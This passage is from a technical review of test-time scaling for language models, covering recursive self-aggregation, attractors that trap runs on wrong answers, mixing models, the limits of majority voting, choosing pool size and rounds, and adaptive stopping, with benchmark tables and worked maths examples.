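3. No smaller set inside A meets the first two conditions.

Both limits were 0.1 in the experiments. Two solutions rarely match word for word, so the researchers had a model summarize each one and grouped the summaries by meaning. They estimated how often runs moved from one group to another and searched for sets of groups that runs seldom left.

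RSA needed an extra step because the number of possible pools is enormous. Rance and colleagues, who used 12 candidates per pool and three per prompt, first studied individual answers. They looked for sets of answers that reproduce themselves, meaning that if a prompt contains at least one member, the new answer belongs to the set at least 70% of the time. They count a pool as trapped when six or more of its 12 answers belong to such a set, so a trapped pool can still contain several answers from outside it. Three candidates drawn from a trapped pool include a member 91% of the time, so each new answer belongs to the set at least 64% of the time. The next pool then has six or more members about 90% of the time, which meets the first condition.

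The team tested 27 combinations of three methods, three models and three benchmarks. The methods were RSA, self-refinement and reasoning cache, in which the model summarizes its latest answer and tries again from the summary. The models were GPT-OSS-120B, Gemma 3 12B and Granite 4.1 8B. The benchmarks were 400 olympiad questions, 39 harder mathematics questions, and the 100 puzzle games that Venkatraman and colleagues used in their experiments. On average, 53.8% of runs entered an attractor within the first four states. For RSA, the figure ranged from 61% to 89%.

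The table gives each method's average over its nine combinations. For pairs of runs on the same question that both ended in attractors, the last column shows how often exactly one attractor contained only wrong answers.

| Method | Trapped within four states | Pairs with one all-wrong attractor |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning cache | 43.7% | 19.1% |
| Self-refinement | 45.1% | 17.4% |
| RSA | 72.6% | 9.7% |

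The middle column, where RSA looks by far the worst, is an uneven comparison because four states contain 48 answers in RSA but only 4 in self-refinement.

A good method should settle on a right answer and stay there, so entering an attractor is not a failure in itself. Coverage often jumped just before runs entered an attractor, probably because many runs had settled on a correct answer. It stopped growing soon afterward.

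Self-refinement kept a correct answer in one run on an olympiad question and failed to reach it in another. The question asks for the smallest n such that, in every convex polygon with 1,001 sides, any n diagonals are together at least as long as the rest. In the first run, the model began with the correct answer, 499,000, and kept repeating it. In the other, it first claimed that any number above half the diagonals would do. It then tested the longest diagonals, although the shortest ones are the hard case. Next it switched to the shortest but kept its old answer. From the fourth answer on, it defended a long, false argument that the regular polygon is the worst case, and it made no further progress.

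#### How many attractors do harm?

Being trapped in an attractor lowers accuracy only if the attractor is wrong and the model could have found the right answer. Rance and colleagues use the last column of the table to put a lower limit on how often this happens. If one run ends in an all-wrong attractor and another run of the same method and model does not, the model can evidently do better on that question. Over all 27 combinations, 15.4% of pairs differed in this way. Each such pair contains one harmful attractor out of two, so at least 7.7% of attractors were harmful. Since 74.7% of runs ended in an attractor, escaping the harmful ones would add about 0.747 × 7.7 = 5.8 percentage points of accuracy.

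The count of harmful attractors is conservative because it misses every question on which both runs got stuck on wrong answers that the model could have avoided. The estimated gain in accuracy is more optimistic, since it holds only if every run that escapes an attractor then finds the right answer. RSA gets trapped more often than the other methods, but by the same reasoning only about 4.9% of its attractors can be shown to be harmful, a smaller share than for the other methods.

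Two RSA runs on the same question ended in different attractors only 5–12% of the time, compared with 20–79% for self-refinement. Rerunning RSA on a question it got wrong is therefore unlikely to help.

In a more direct test of whether repeated rounds find anything new, four rounds of aggregation did no better overall at finding correct answers than generating more independent ones. Rance and colleagues counted the questions that GPT-OSS-120B answered correctly at any point in five RSA pools, 60 answers in all. The share was 80.0% on the olympiad questions, compared with 82.8% for 60 independent answers. It was 66.7% compared with 64.5% on the harder mathematics set, and 79.0% for both methods on the games. The comparison matches the number of answers but not the amount of computation. It also leaves out the main benefit of RSA, which is making correct answers common enough to return.

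### Mixing models to escape

Rance and colleagues reasoned that different models have different biases, so one model may not get stuck on the same wrong answer as another. They therefore pick one of the three models at random to write each answer. GPT-OSS-120B is by far the strongest, and the other two are there mainly to keep it from getting stuck.

Mixing weaker models with GPT-OSS-120B cut the share of runs trapped within four states by an average of 21.2 percentage points compared with GPT-OSS-120B alone. RSA's coverage rose from 80.0% to 87.2% on the olympiad questions, and by two or three points on the other two benchmarks. The weaker models' own solutions don't explain this gain, because 60 independent answers from the mixture covered slightly fewer questions than 60 from GPT-OSS-120B.

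The researchers chose one olympiad question as an example. With GPT-OSS-120B alone, RSA always returned 17,424, because an otherwise correct derivation included some even numbers it should have excluded. Gemma used a different approach and answered 132, which was further from the correct answer. Given both solutions, GPT-OSS-120B identified the conflict between them and produced 263. In the next round it corrected this to 69,169, the right answer.

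However, plain mixing lowered the accuracy of RSA's final answer. The mixture also lost correct answers, and the strong model was best at keeping them when it worked alone. Rance and colleagues therefore raised the strong model's share of the answers during the run, from about 83% at the start to 100% by the end. This version cost about 3.5% less than RSA with the strong model alone and beat it by 2.2 points on the olympiad questions (about nine more out of 400) and 2.3 points on the games (about two more out of 100).

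The remedy gives up RSA's premise that one model can improve its own answers without outside help. The other models supply ideas and errors that the first model would not have produced, though they are not verifiers because they don't score anything. Two ways of adding variety with a single model did not work. Randomly rewording the problem before each call left RSA's coverage about the same on the games and lowered it by 1.6 and 4.2 points on the mathematics sets, and raising the temperature made no meaningful difference.

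Mixing doesn't help on every benchmark. On ARC-AGI-1, the easier predecessor of ARC-AGI-2, only 22–26% of single-model RSA runs got trapped early, and mixing lowered coverage from 59.7% to 54.8%. Rance and colleagues suggest that these puzzles lack a clear goal that a model could use to convince itself that a wrong answer is right. That explanation is doubtful, because a solver can test a proposed rule on the example grids. Perhaps that test keeps wrong answers from taking hold.

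### When models read each other's solutions

Solutions can lose variety even when they come from several models. In *The Interaction Tax*, Ann, Liu and Tan (2026) studied teams of Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 11 optimization tasks, such as packing circles into a square, where a program scored every solution. When the three models worked independently and one of them then merged their proposals, as in Mixture-of-Agents, the average distance between solutions fell from 0.315 to 0.229 in a single step.

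On five of seven tasks, the merging model copied the best proposal at least 80% of the time rather than combining proposals. Copying was often sensible because the model was given the scores, but an aggregator in RSA has no scores. On the other two tasks, merging improved on the best proposal 60% of the time for circle packing and produced something worse half the time for a problem about sets of whole numbers and their differences.

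Ann and colleagues also compared each collaboration method with independent attempts by the same models. Three methods in which team members revise or criticize each other's full solutions gained 0.012 to 0.051 on a scale from 0 to 1 when every member was the same model, but lost 0.024 to 0.078 when the team mixed different models. The researchers conclude that reading complete solutions erases the differences that make a mixed team useful. This fits Rance and colleagues' finding that plain mixing widened the search but lowered final accuracy.

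The evidence that loss of variety explains the worse results is weak. After a debate between models, the distance between solutions was still 0.312, so debate did worse without any visible loss of variety. Independent solutions from a single model were also 0.312 apart, so by this measure three models were hardly more varied than one. The benefit of a mixed team came almost entirely from one task, on which GPT-4o gave the same trivial but high-scoring answer every time.

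Two further tasks suggest when a correct minority can survive. In one, the models had to choose valuable items without exceeding a weight limit, and a critic could find a violation by adding up the weights. Mixed teams produced a valid solution in all ten debates, while a single model did so in two of ten. In the other, the models had to choose numbers from 1 to 100 with no three evenly spaced, which made violations much harder to spot. Mixed teams failed every time, while the single model succeeded in six of ten debates. With so few debates, the evidence is only suggestive, but it supports the idea that other solutions help when their errors are easy to see.

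### Protecting correct answers with one model

A developer who wants to stay with one model can prune the old pool by pairwise judging, but keeping old candidates is safer. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* cites work in which keeping earlier data prevented the losses caused by replacing it. OpenDeepThink and the circle-packing version of Squeeze Evolve keep old candidates, but both also changed other parts of the procedure, so their results don't show how much of RSA's coverage loss this would prevent.

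## How the gains change as samples and rounds increase

A method that keeps old candidates won't lose a correct answer once it has found one, but it can still fail to return that answer. For example, majority voting keeps every candidate, yet extra samples can make it less accurate.

### The limit of majority voting

Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a problem 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and scattered wrong answers otherwise. A vote over 16 samples is right slightly more often than a single sample, about 32% of the time, because the scattered answers rarely win. But a vote over 160 samples is right only about 6% of the time, because the common wrong answer nearly always gets more votes. With unlimited samples, voting always returns the model's most likely answer, which is wrong for this problem.

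Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models*, prove how quickly this happens. If the correct answer has probability p_c and some wrong answer has a higher probability p_w, then a vote over N samples satisfies

$$\Pr(\text{correct}) \le e^{-N\left(\sqrt{p_w}-\sqrt{p_c}\right)^2}.$$

In the example above, the bound falls below 0.1% at 1,000 samples. When the correct answer is the most likely one, a similar bound implies that accuracy approaches 100% as the number of samples grows.

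Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, give a real case from HMMT-2025. The problem asks for the smallest possible value of xyz, where x, y and z are positive and

$$x^{\log_2(yz)} = 2^8\cdot 3^4,\quad y^{\log_2(zx)} = 2^9\cdot 3^6,\quad z^{\log_2(xy)} = 2^5\cdot 3^{10}.$$

Taking logarithms gives two solutions:

$$(\log_2 x,\ \log_2 y,\ \log_2 z) = \pm\,(2,\ 3,\ 1+2\log_2 3).$$

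The plus sign makes xyz equal to 576, and the minus sign makes it 1/576, the correct answer. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B often treated all three numbers as greater than 1 and missed the second solution. Of its 128 attempts, 67 gave 576 and 45 gave 1/576.

Making the samples more varied doesn't reliably help. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) points out that any chance of a correct answer, however small, improves coverage, while voting works only when the correct answer is the most likely one. Variety that shifts probability away from the correct answer can make voting less accurate.

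PaCoRe's results show the plateau on whole contests. Hu and colleagues compared their trained aggregator with majority voting over samples from its starting model. The last column gives the tokens generated per HMMT-2025 problem.

| Method | AIME-2025 | HMMT-2025 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote over 4 | 87.0 | 82.3 | 193,000 |
| Vote over 16 | 88.5 | 85.9 | 773,000 |
| Vote over 64 | 89.5 | 85.1 | 3,094,000 |
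| Vote over 256 | 90.0 | 84.7 | 12,376,000 |
| PaCoRe, 4 attempts then 1 | 89.7 | 88.1 | 243,000 |
| PaCoRe, 16 then 1 | 92.5 | 92.9 | 869,000 |

On HMMT-2025, voting scores peak at 16 samples and then fall by about a third of a problem. The smallest PaCoRe configuration scores higher than the largest vote while using a fiftieth of the tokens. On AIME-2025, voting scores are still rising slowly at 256 samples, but they are only 1.5 points higher than at 16. PaCoRe's lead comes partly from its extra training, so the table is better evidence that voting plateaus than that aggregation helps in general.

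### How many candidates to read at once

RSA has three settings: the number of candidates in each prompt (K), the number of pools (T) and the size of each pool (N). Venkatraman and colleagues varied them one at a time with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507.

With the population fixed at N = 16 answers, the largest improvement came from raising K, the number of answers combined in each prompt, from 1 to 2. Raising K beyond 3 helped little on most tasks. The paper suggests this may be because the model can't pay attention to very long prompts.

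Counting suggests another reason. After r rounds of aggregation, a solution can draw on at most K^r members of the first pool. With K = 1, that is always one member. Drawing on all 16 takes at least four rounds with K = 2, three with K = 3 and two with K = 4. Raising K from 1 to 2 therefore makes combination possible, while raising it from 3 to 4 lowers the minimum by only one round, out of the nine in a run of ten pools.

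### How many rounds to run

More rounds raised accuracy on every task except the pattern puzzles from Reasoning Gym (its "Cognition" and "ARC" categories), where accuracy fell after about five steps. As Farmanfarmaian notes, the round-by-round scores appear only in a graph, so the exact change from each round is unknown. But the published results for one aggregation and for ten pools let us split the total gain into two parts, which the table gives in percentage points.

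| Task | First aggregation | Eight later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| AIME-2025 | 12.6 | 16.7 |
| HMMT-2025 | 9.0 | 11.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 2.3 | 4.8 |
| Puzzles: games | 11.3 | 3.8 |
| Puzzles: patterns | 6.3 | 3.3 |
| SuperGPQA | 4.1 | 1.5 |

On every task, the first round of aggregation added more than the average later round. It produced about two-thirds to three-quarters of the gain on the puzzles and the multiple-choice questions, but in mathematics and programming the later rounds together added more than the first. The later rounds added about two points each on AIME-2025 and about 0.6 each on LiveCodeBench. Each later round requires 16 more calls.

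### How large to make the pool

Pool size does not affect how likely a random solution is to be right after the first aggregation, because a group of four fresh candidates is statistically the same whether it comes from a pool of 4 or 400. A larger pool can help only from the second aggregation onwards, when solutions start to draw on candidates from different groups.

Venkatraman and colleagues tried pools of 4, 8, 16 and 32, with K = 4 and T = 10. Accuracy always rose at first as the pool grew, but it dropped slightly for the largest pools on AIME-2025 and the game puzzles. They attribute the drop to slow mixing. A lone correct candidate appears in four groups per round on average, whatever the size of the pool. If the model succeeds in half of those groups, the number of correct solutions at most doubles each round. Starting from one correct candidate, correct solutions then need at least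 two rounds to fill a quarter of a pool of 16, and at least five for a pool of 128.

Buvanesh and colleagues found a bigger loss with much larger pools. When they ran RSA with GPT-OSS-20B on 131 LiveCodeBench problems, raising N from 8 to 128 lowered the final accuracy by six percentage points, or about eight problems, while using around 16 times as much compute. Slow mixing can't be the whole explanation, because the larger pools had already levelled off at a lower accuracy by the tenth round.

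Another failure occurred on one of the problems, where the model sometimes tried to call a tool to test its code. The benchmark doesn't support tool calls and accepts only a finished Python program, and 95% of these responses scored zero. In a pool of 128, they rose from 5.8% of the first round to 40% of the last, because the model copied the behaviour from the candidates it read. They stayed rare in pools of eight.

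A larger pool is more likely to include both rare good ideas and rare bad habits. If 5.8% of responses show a bad habit, a pool of eight has no such response about 62% of the time, while a pool of 128 has about seven on average. This is only one problem, and Buvanesh and colleagues present it as one contributing cause, so it may not account for most of the six points.

Pruning the candidates after each round reversed the decline. The model rated the candidates in random groups of four, repeated this with new groups, and averaged each candidate's ratings, a scoring method that Buvanesh and colleagues call SCORPIO. Only the better-rated half went into the next round's prompts. With this pruning, RSA improved as the pool grew, and accuracy on the tool-call problem rose from 40% to 87%.

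### Does coverage limit what RSA can reach?

Venkatraman and colleagues describe Pass@N as an upper bound on RSA's performance and report that Pass@1 converges to it over successive rounds. For any one pool, the bound is true by definition, because a random member can't be right more often than the pool contains a right answer. The more interesting claim is that the first pool's coverage limits all later pools, so a developer could predict the final accuracy from the initial samples.

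This limit is only an observed pattern, because an aggregator can write an answer that no candidate contained. If a model found the right answer from four wrong candidates 3% of the time, a round of 16 aggregations would have a 39% chance of finding it at least once. In Maheswaran and colleagues' tests, GPT-OSS models sometimes recovered in this way but Qwen3 models never did, so the limit is probably firmer for weaker models.

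RSA has more often fallen short of this limit than exceeded it. One reason is that coverage can fall over the rounds, as it did on LiveCodeBench. In Buvanesh and colleagues' tests, RSA levelled off about 12 points below Pass@N with a pool of 8 and about 26 points below it with a pool of 128. Coverage therefore indicates how much there is to gain but poorly predicts how much RSA will gain, especially with large pools.

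### Dividing up a fixed budget

Venkatraman and colleagues advise choosing N, K and T together. If there is time for many rounds, K can be small as long as N is large. If there is time for only a few rounds and the prompt can't hold more candidates, N should be small too, because a large pool that hasn't mixed is less useful than a small, well-mixed one.

With K = 4, 160 generations can form either ten pools of 16, which is the standard setting, or two pools of 80, with 80 fresh solutions followed by 80 aggregations. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, the first pool has a 56% chance of containing a correct candidate with 16 candidates and a 98% chance with 80.

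But RSA returns a random member of the last pool, and with two pools that answer draws on only four fresh candidates. Its expected accuracy is therefore the same as for a single aggregation, which takes five calls. That accuracy is 56.5% on AIME-2025 and 51.9% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 73.2% and 56.7% for ten pools of 16. The extra coverage therefore doesn't improve expected accuracy, though a majority vote over the 80 aggregated answers would recover some of the benefit in mathematics. It would not do so in programming.

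The second way is faster, though, because it needs only two calls in sequence instead of ten. A developer who can wait for five calls in sequence could run five pools of eight, which takes 40 calls. Four of these runs in parallel would use all 160 calls, and a vote among their results would decide the final answer.

### Choosing from a larger pool

Methods that select an answer instead of rewriting also fall further behind coverage (Pass@N) as the pool grows. Buvanesh and colleagues tested V1-Infer, the pairwise tournament from Singh and colleagues, with GPT-OSS-20B. Increasing the pool from 8 to 128 candidates raised accuracy modestly, but the gap between accuracy and Pass@N grew from about 5 points to 11 on LiveCodeBench and from about 6 to 11 on HMMT-2025.

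More judging doesn't close the gap, for much the same reason that more votes don't. Take a correct and a wrong candidate, and let p be the chance that the model scores the wrong one at least as high. This chance splits into two parts:

$$p = p^2 + p(1-p).$$

The second part measures inconsistency and shrinks to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. Averaging more ratings pushes p towards 0 for pairs that the model usually ranks correctly, but towards 1 for pairs that it usually gets wrong. The rankings therefore become more stable, but further averaging won't correct the mistakes that remain. Extrapolating from their measurements, Buvanesh and colleagues estimate that with enough judging, 91–99% of the ranking error would come from the first part, which they call bias.

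Rating solutions in groups instead of one at a time can reduce the bias itself. On the problem about xyz, one solution that answered 576 received 10 out of 10 in 19 of 20 ratings when the model saw it alone, but a 1 or a 2 in 17 of 20 when the model rated it in random groups of four. Using a different model as the judge can also help. When GPT-OSS-20B judged programs by the smaller Qwen3.5-4B, the chosen program was right 71.6% of the time, compared with 57.0% when Qwen judged its own.

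### When the candidates don't fit in the prompt

Prompt length limits K, the number of solutions combined in each prompt, and longer solutions lower that limit. Venkatraman and colleagues capped the small Qwen model's solutions at 8,192 tokens, so four could take up about 33,000 tokens. They capped solutions from a related model trained for reasoning at 32,768 tokens, so four could reach 131,000. PaCoRe and Markovian RSA shorten the prompt by passing on only conclusions or endings.

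The problem is worse for agents, which are models that work through a long task by calling tools such as web search. The record of a single attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and the one piece of evidence that matters may be anywhere in it. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Lee, Yen and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes the aggregator an agent too. The system, AggAgent, keeps the records out of the prompt and gives the model tools to fetch the final answers, search one record for keywords, read a chosen stretch of a record in full, and submit its own answer, but not to search the web again.

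The researchers tested the method on six benchmarks, four of difficult search questions and two of long written reports, with eight attempts per question. The same model made the attempts and combined them. The table gives average scores.

| Model | Single attempt | Most confident attempt | Combining final answers | Combining summaries | AggAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 30.0 | 39.0 | 42.6 | 41.2 | 47.9 |
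| Qwen3.5-122B | 40.2 | 49.8 | 52.8 | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 44.0 | 52.8 | 54.9 | 53.9 | 57.3 |

AggAgent added 5.7% to the cost of the eight attempts. Combining only the final answers added 3.7%. Summarizing every record first added 41% and performed worse than both other methods.

Much of AggAgent's advantage comes from written reports. On a set of hard medical questions, GLM-4.7-Flash scored 8.7 with one attempt, 15.7 by combining final answers and 28.0 with AggAgent. On BrowseComp, a set of web-search questions with short answers, combining final answers scored 53.3% and AggAgent scored 56.0%, a difference of four questions out of 150. When AggAgent had to pick one attempt instead of writing its own answer, it stayed competitive on search questions but did much worse on reports. Picking one report loses any good sections in the others, whereas a search answer is usually right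 or wrong as a whole.

AggAgent also gives a clear case of aggregation exceeding coverage. When the stronger MiniMax model combined attempts by GLM-4.7-Flash on another search benchmark, BrowseComp-Plus, it scored higher than Pass@8. MiniMax may have already known some of the answers, so this doesn't show that a model can exceed coverage by combining its own attempts. AggAgent aggregates only once, so these results don't show whether a second round would help.

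### Deciding when to stop

A fixed number of samples or rounds wastes compute on easy problems. Several rules let majority voting stop early. *BARS* (2026) describes one that stops as soon as the last few answers are identical, and another that stops once the leading answer is ahead of the runner-up by a margin that grows with the square root of the number of samples. *Best-of-∞* (2025) proves that a suitable rule can find the model's most likely answer with a probability as close to 100% as desired, using a finite number of samples.

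These rules save computation but don't change the limit of voting. On the problem about xyz, three identical answers in a row are over three times as likely to be 576 as the correct answer, 1/576, so a rule that stops after three identical answers will usually stop at the wrong one.

Zhao, Jiang and colleagues apply the same idea to RSA in *BARSA*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper. They built the method for the third AI Mathematical Olympiad prize, a competition in which one time budget covers all the problems. After each round, BARSA checks how the answers are distributed and estimates how long another round would take, then either accepts the current answer or continues. Stopping early when the answers agree leaves more time for problems on which they differ.

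Over repeated submissions to the public leaderboard, BARSA averaged 40.38 points. Plain RSA averaged 37.91 and a vote over eight samples averaged 36.70, both with a scheduler that also adjusted to the time available. BARSA's scores also varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.74 compared with about 1.6 for the other two. The researchers call these results observational because they come from competition entries rather than a controlled experiment.

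Further rounds helped most when the correct answer was in the minority or the distribution of answers was unstable. Recursive self-aggregation (RSA) remained vulnerable when a convincing wrong answer had the majority. A stopping rule based on agreement can't detect this error, because the pool can agree on a wrong answer as strongly as on the right one.

The benefit of adaptive stopping can be small, as a related method shows. In *Compute-Aware Mixture-of-Agents*, Gupta and Akash used agreement among answers to decide when to stop aggregating and which models to call. With two small models on GSM8K's word problems, the method scored 85.0%, five points better than a fixed single layer of aggregation but no better than a vote over four samples. It used 1.4 times as many tokens as the single layer. With three copies of one model, the setting closest to RSA, the gain disappeared.

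### Do the curves hold for stronger models?

The newest models could still gain a lot from better selection or aggregation. Buvanesh and colleagues report that on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 4, Pass@5 exceeds Pass@1 by 13.0 points for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Gains from selection also level off for strong models. When Gemini 3.1 Pro judged summaries of its own eight attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1, accuracy stopped rising about nine points below Pass@8. Its ratings continued to become more consistent but remained biased.

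There is much less evidence on RSA's own settings. Venkatraman and colleagues varied N and K with Gemini 3 Flash, but only on ARC-AGI-2. For *Pushing the Frontiers of Self‑Aggregation*, the RSA team ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 on the same benchmark with pools of 8 and 16, but for only three steps to save money. Two pool sizes are too few to show how the gain changes with pool size. Sonnet 4.6 gained over 15 points in three steps. On research-level mathematics questions, Gemini 3 Flash reached 63%, also in three steps. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* left out frontier models because of their cost.

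The limit of voting applies to models of any strength, because voting selects the most common answer. A stronger model will have fewer problems on which its most likely answer is wrong, but voting will still fail on those. Reading at least two candidates probably also helps models of any strength, since a single candidate leaves nothing to combine.

The best values of N, K and T are much less likely to carry over. A model that handles long prompts better could use a larger K. A model that recognizes a lone correct solution more reliably would spread it in fewer rounds, which fits the large gains in three steps. The harm from large pools is hardest to predict because it depends on how readily a model copies flaws from its own earlier answers, and the only test with pools as large as 128 used a 20-billion-parameter model on 131 programming problems.
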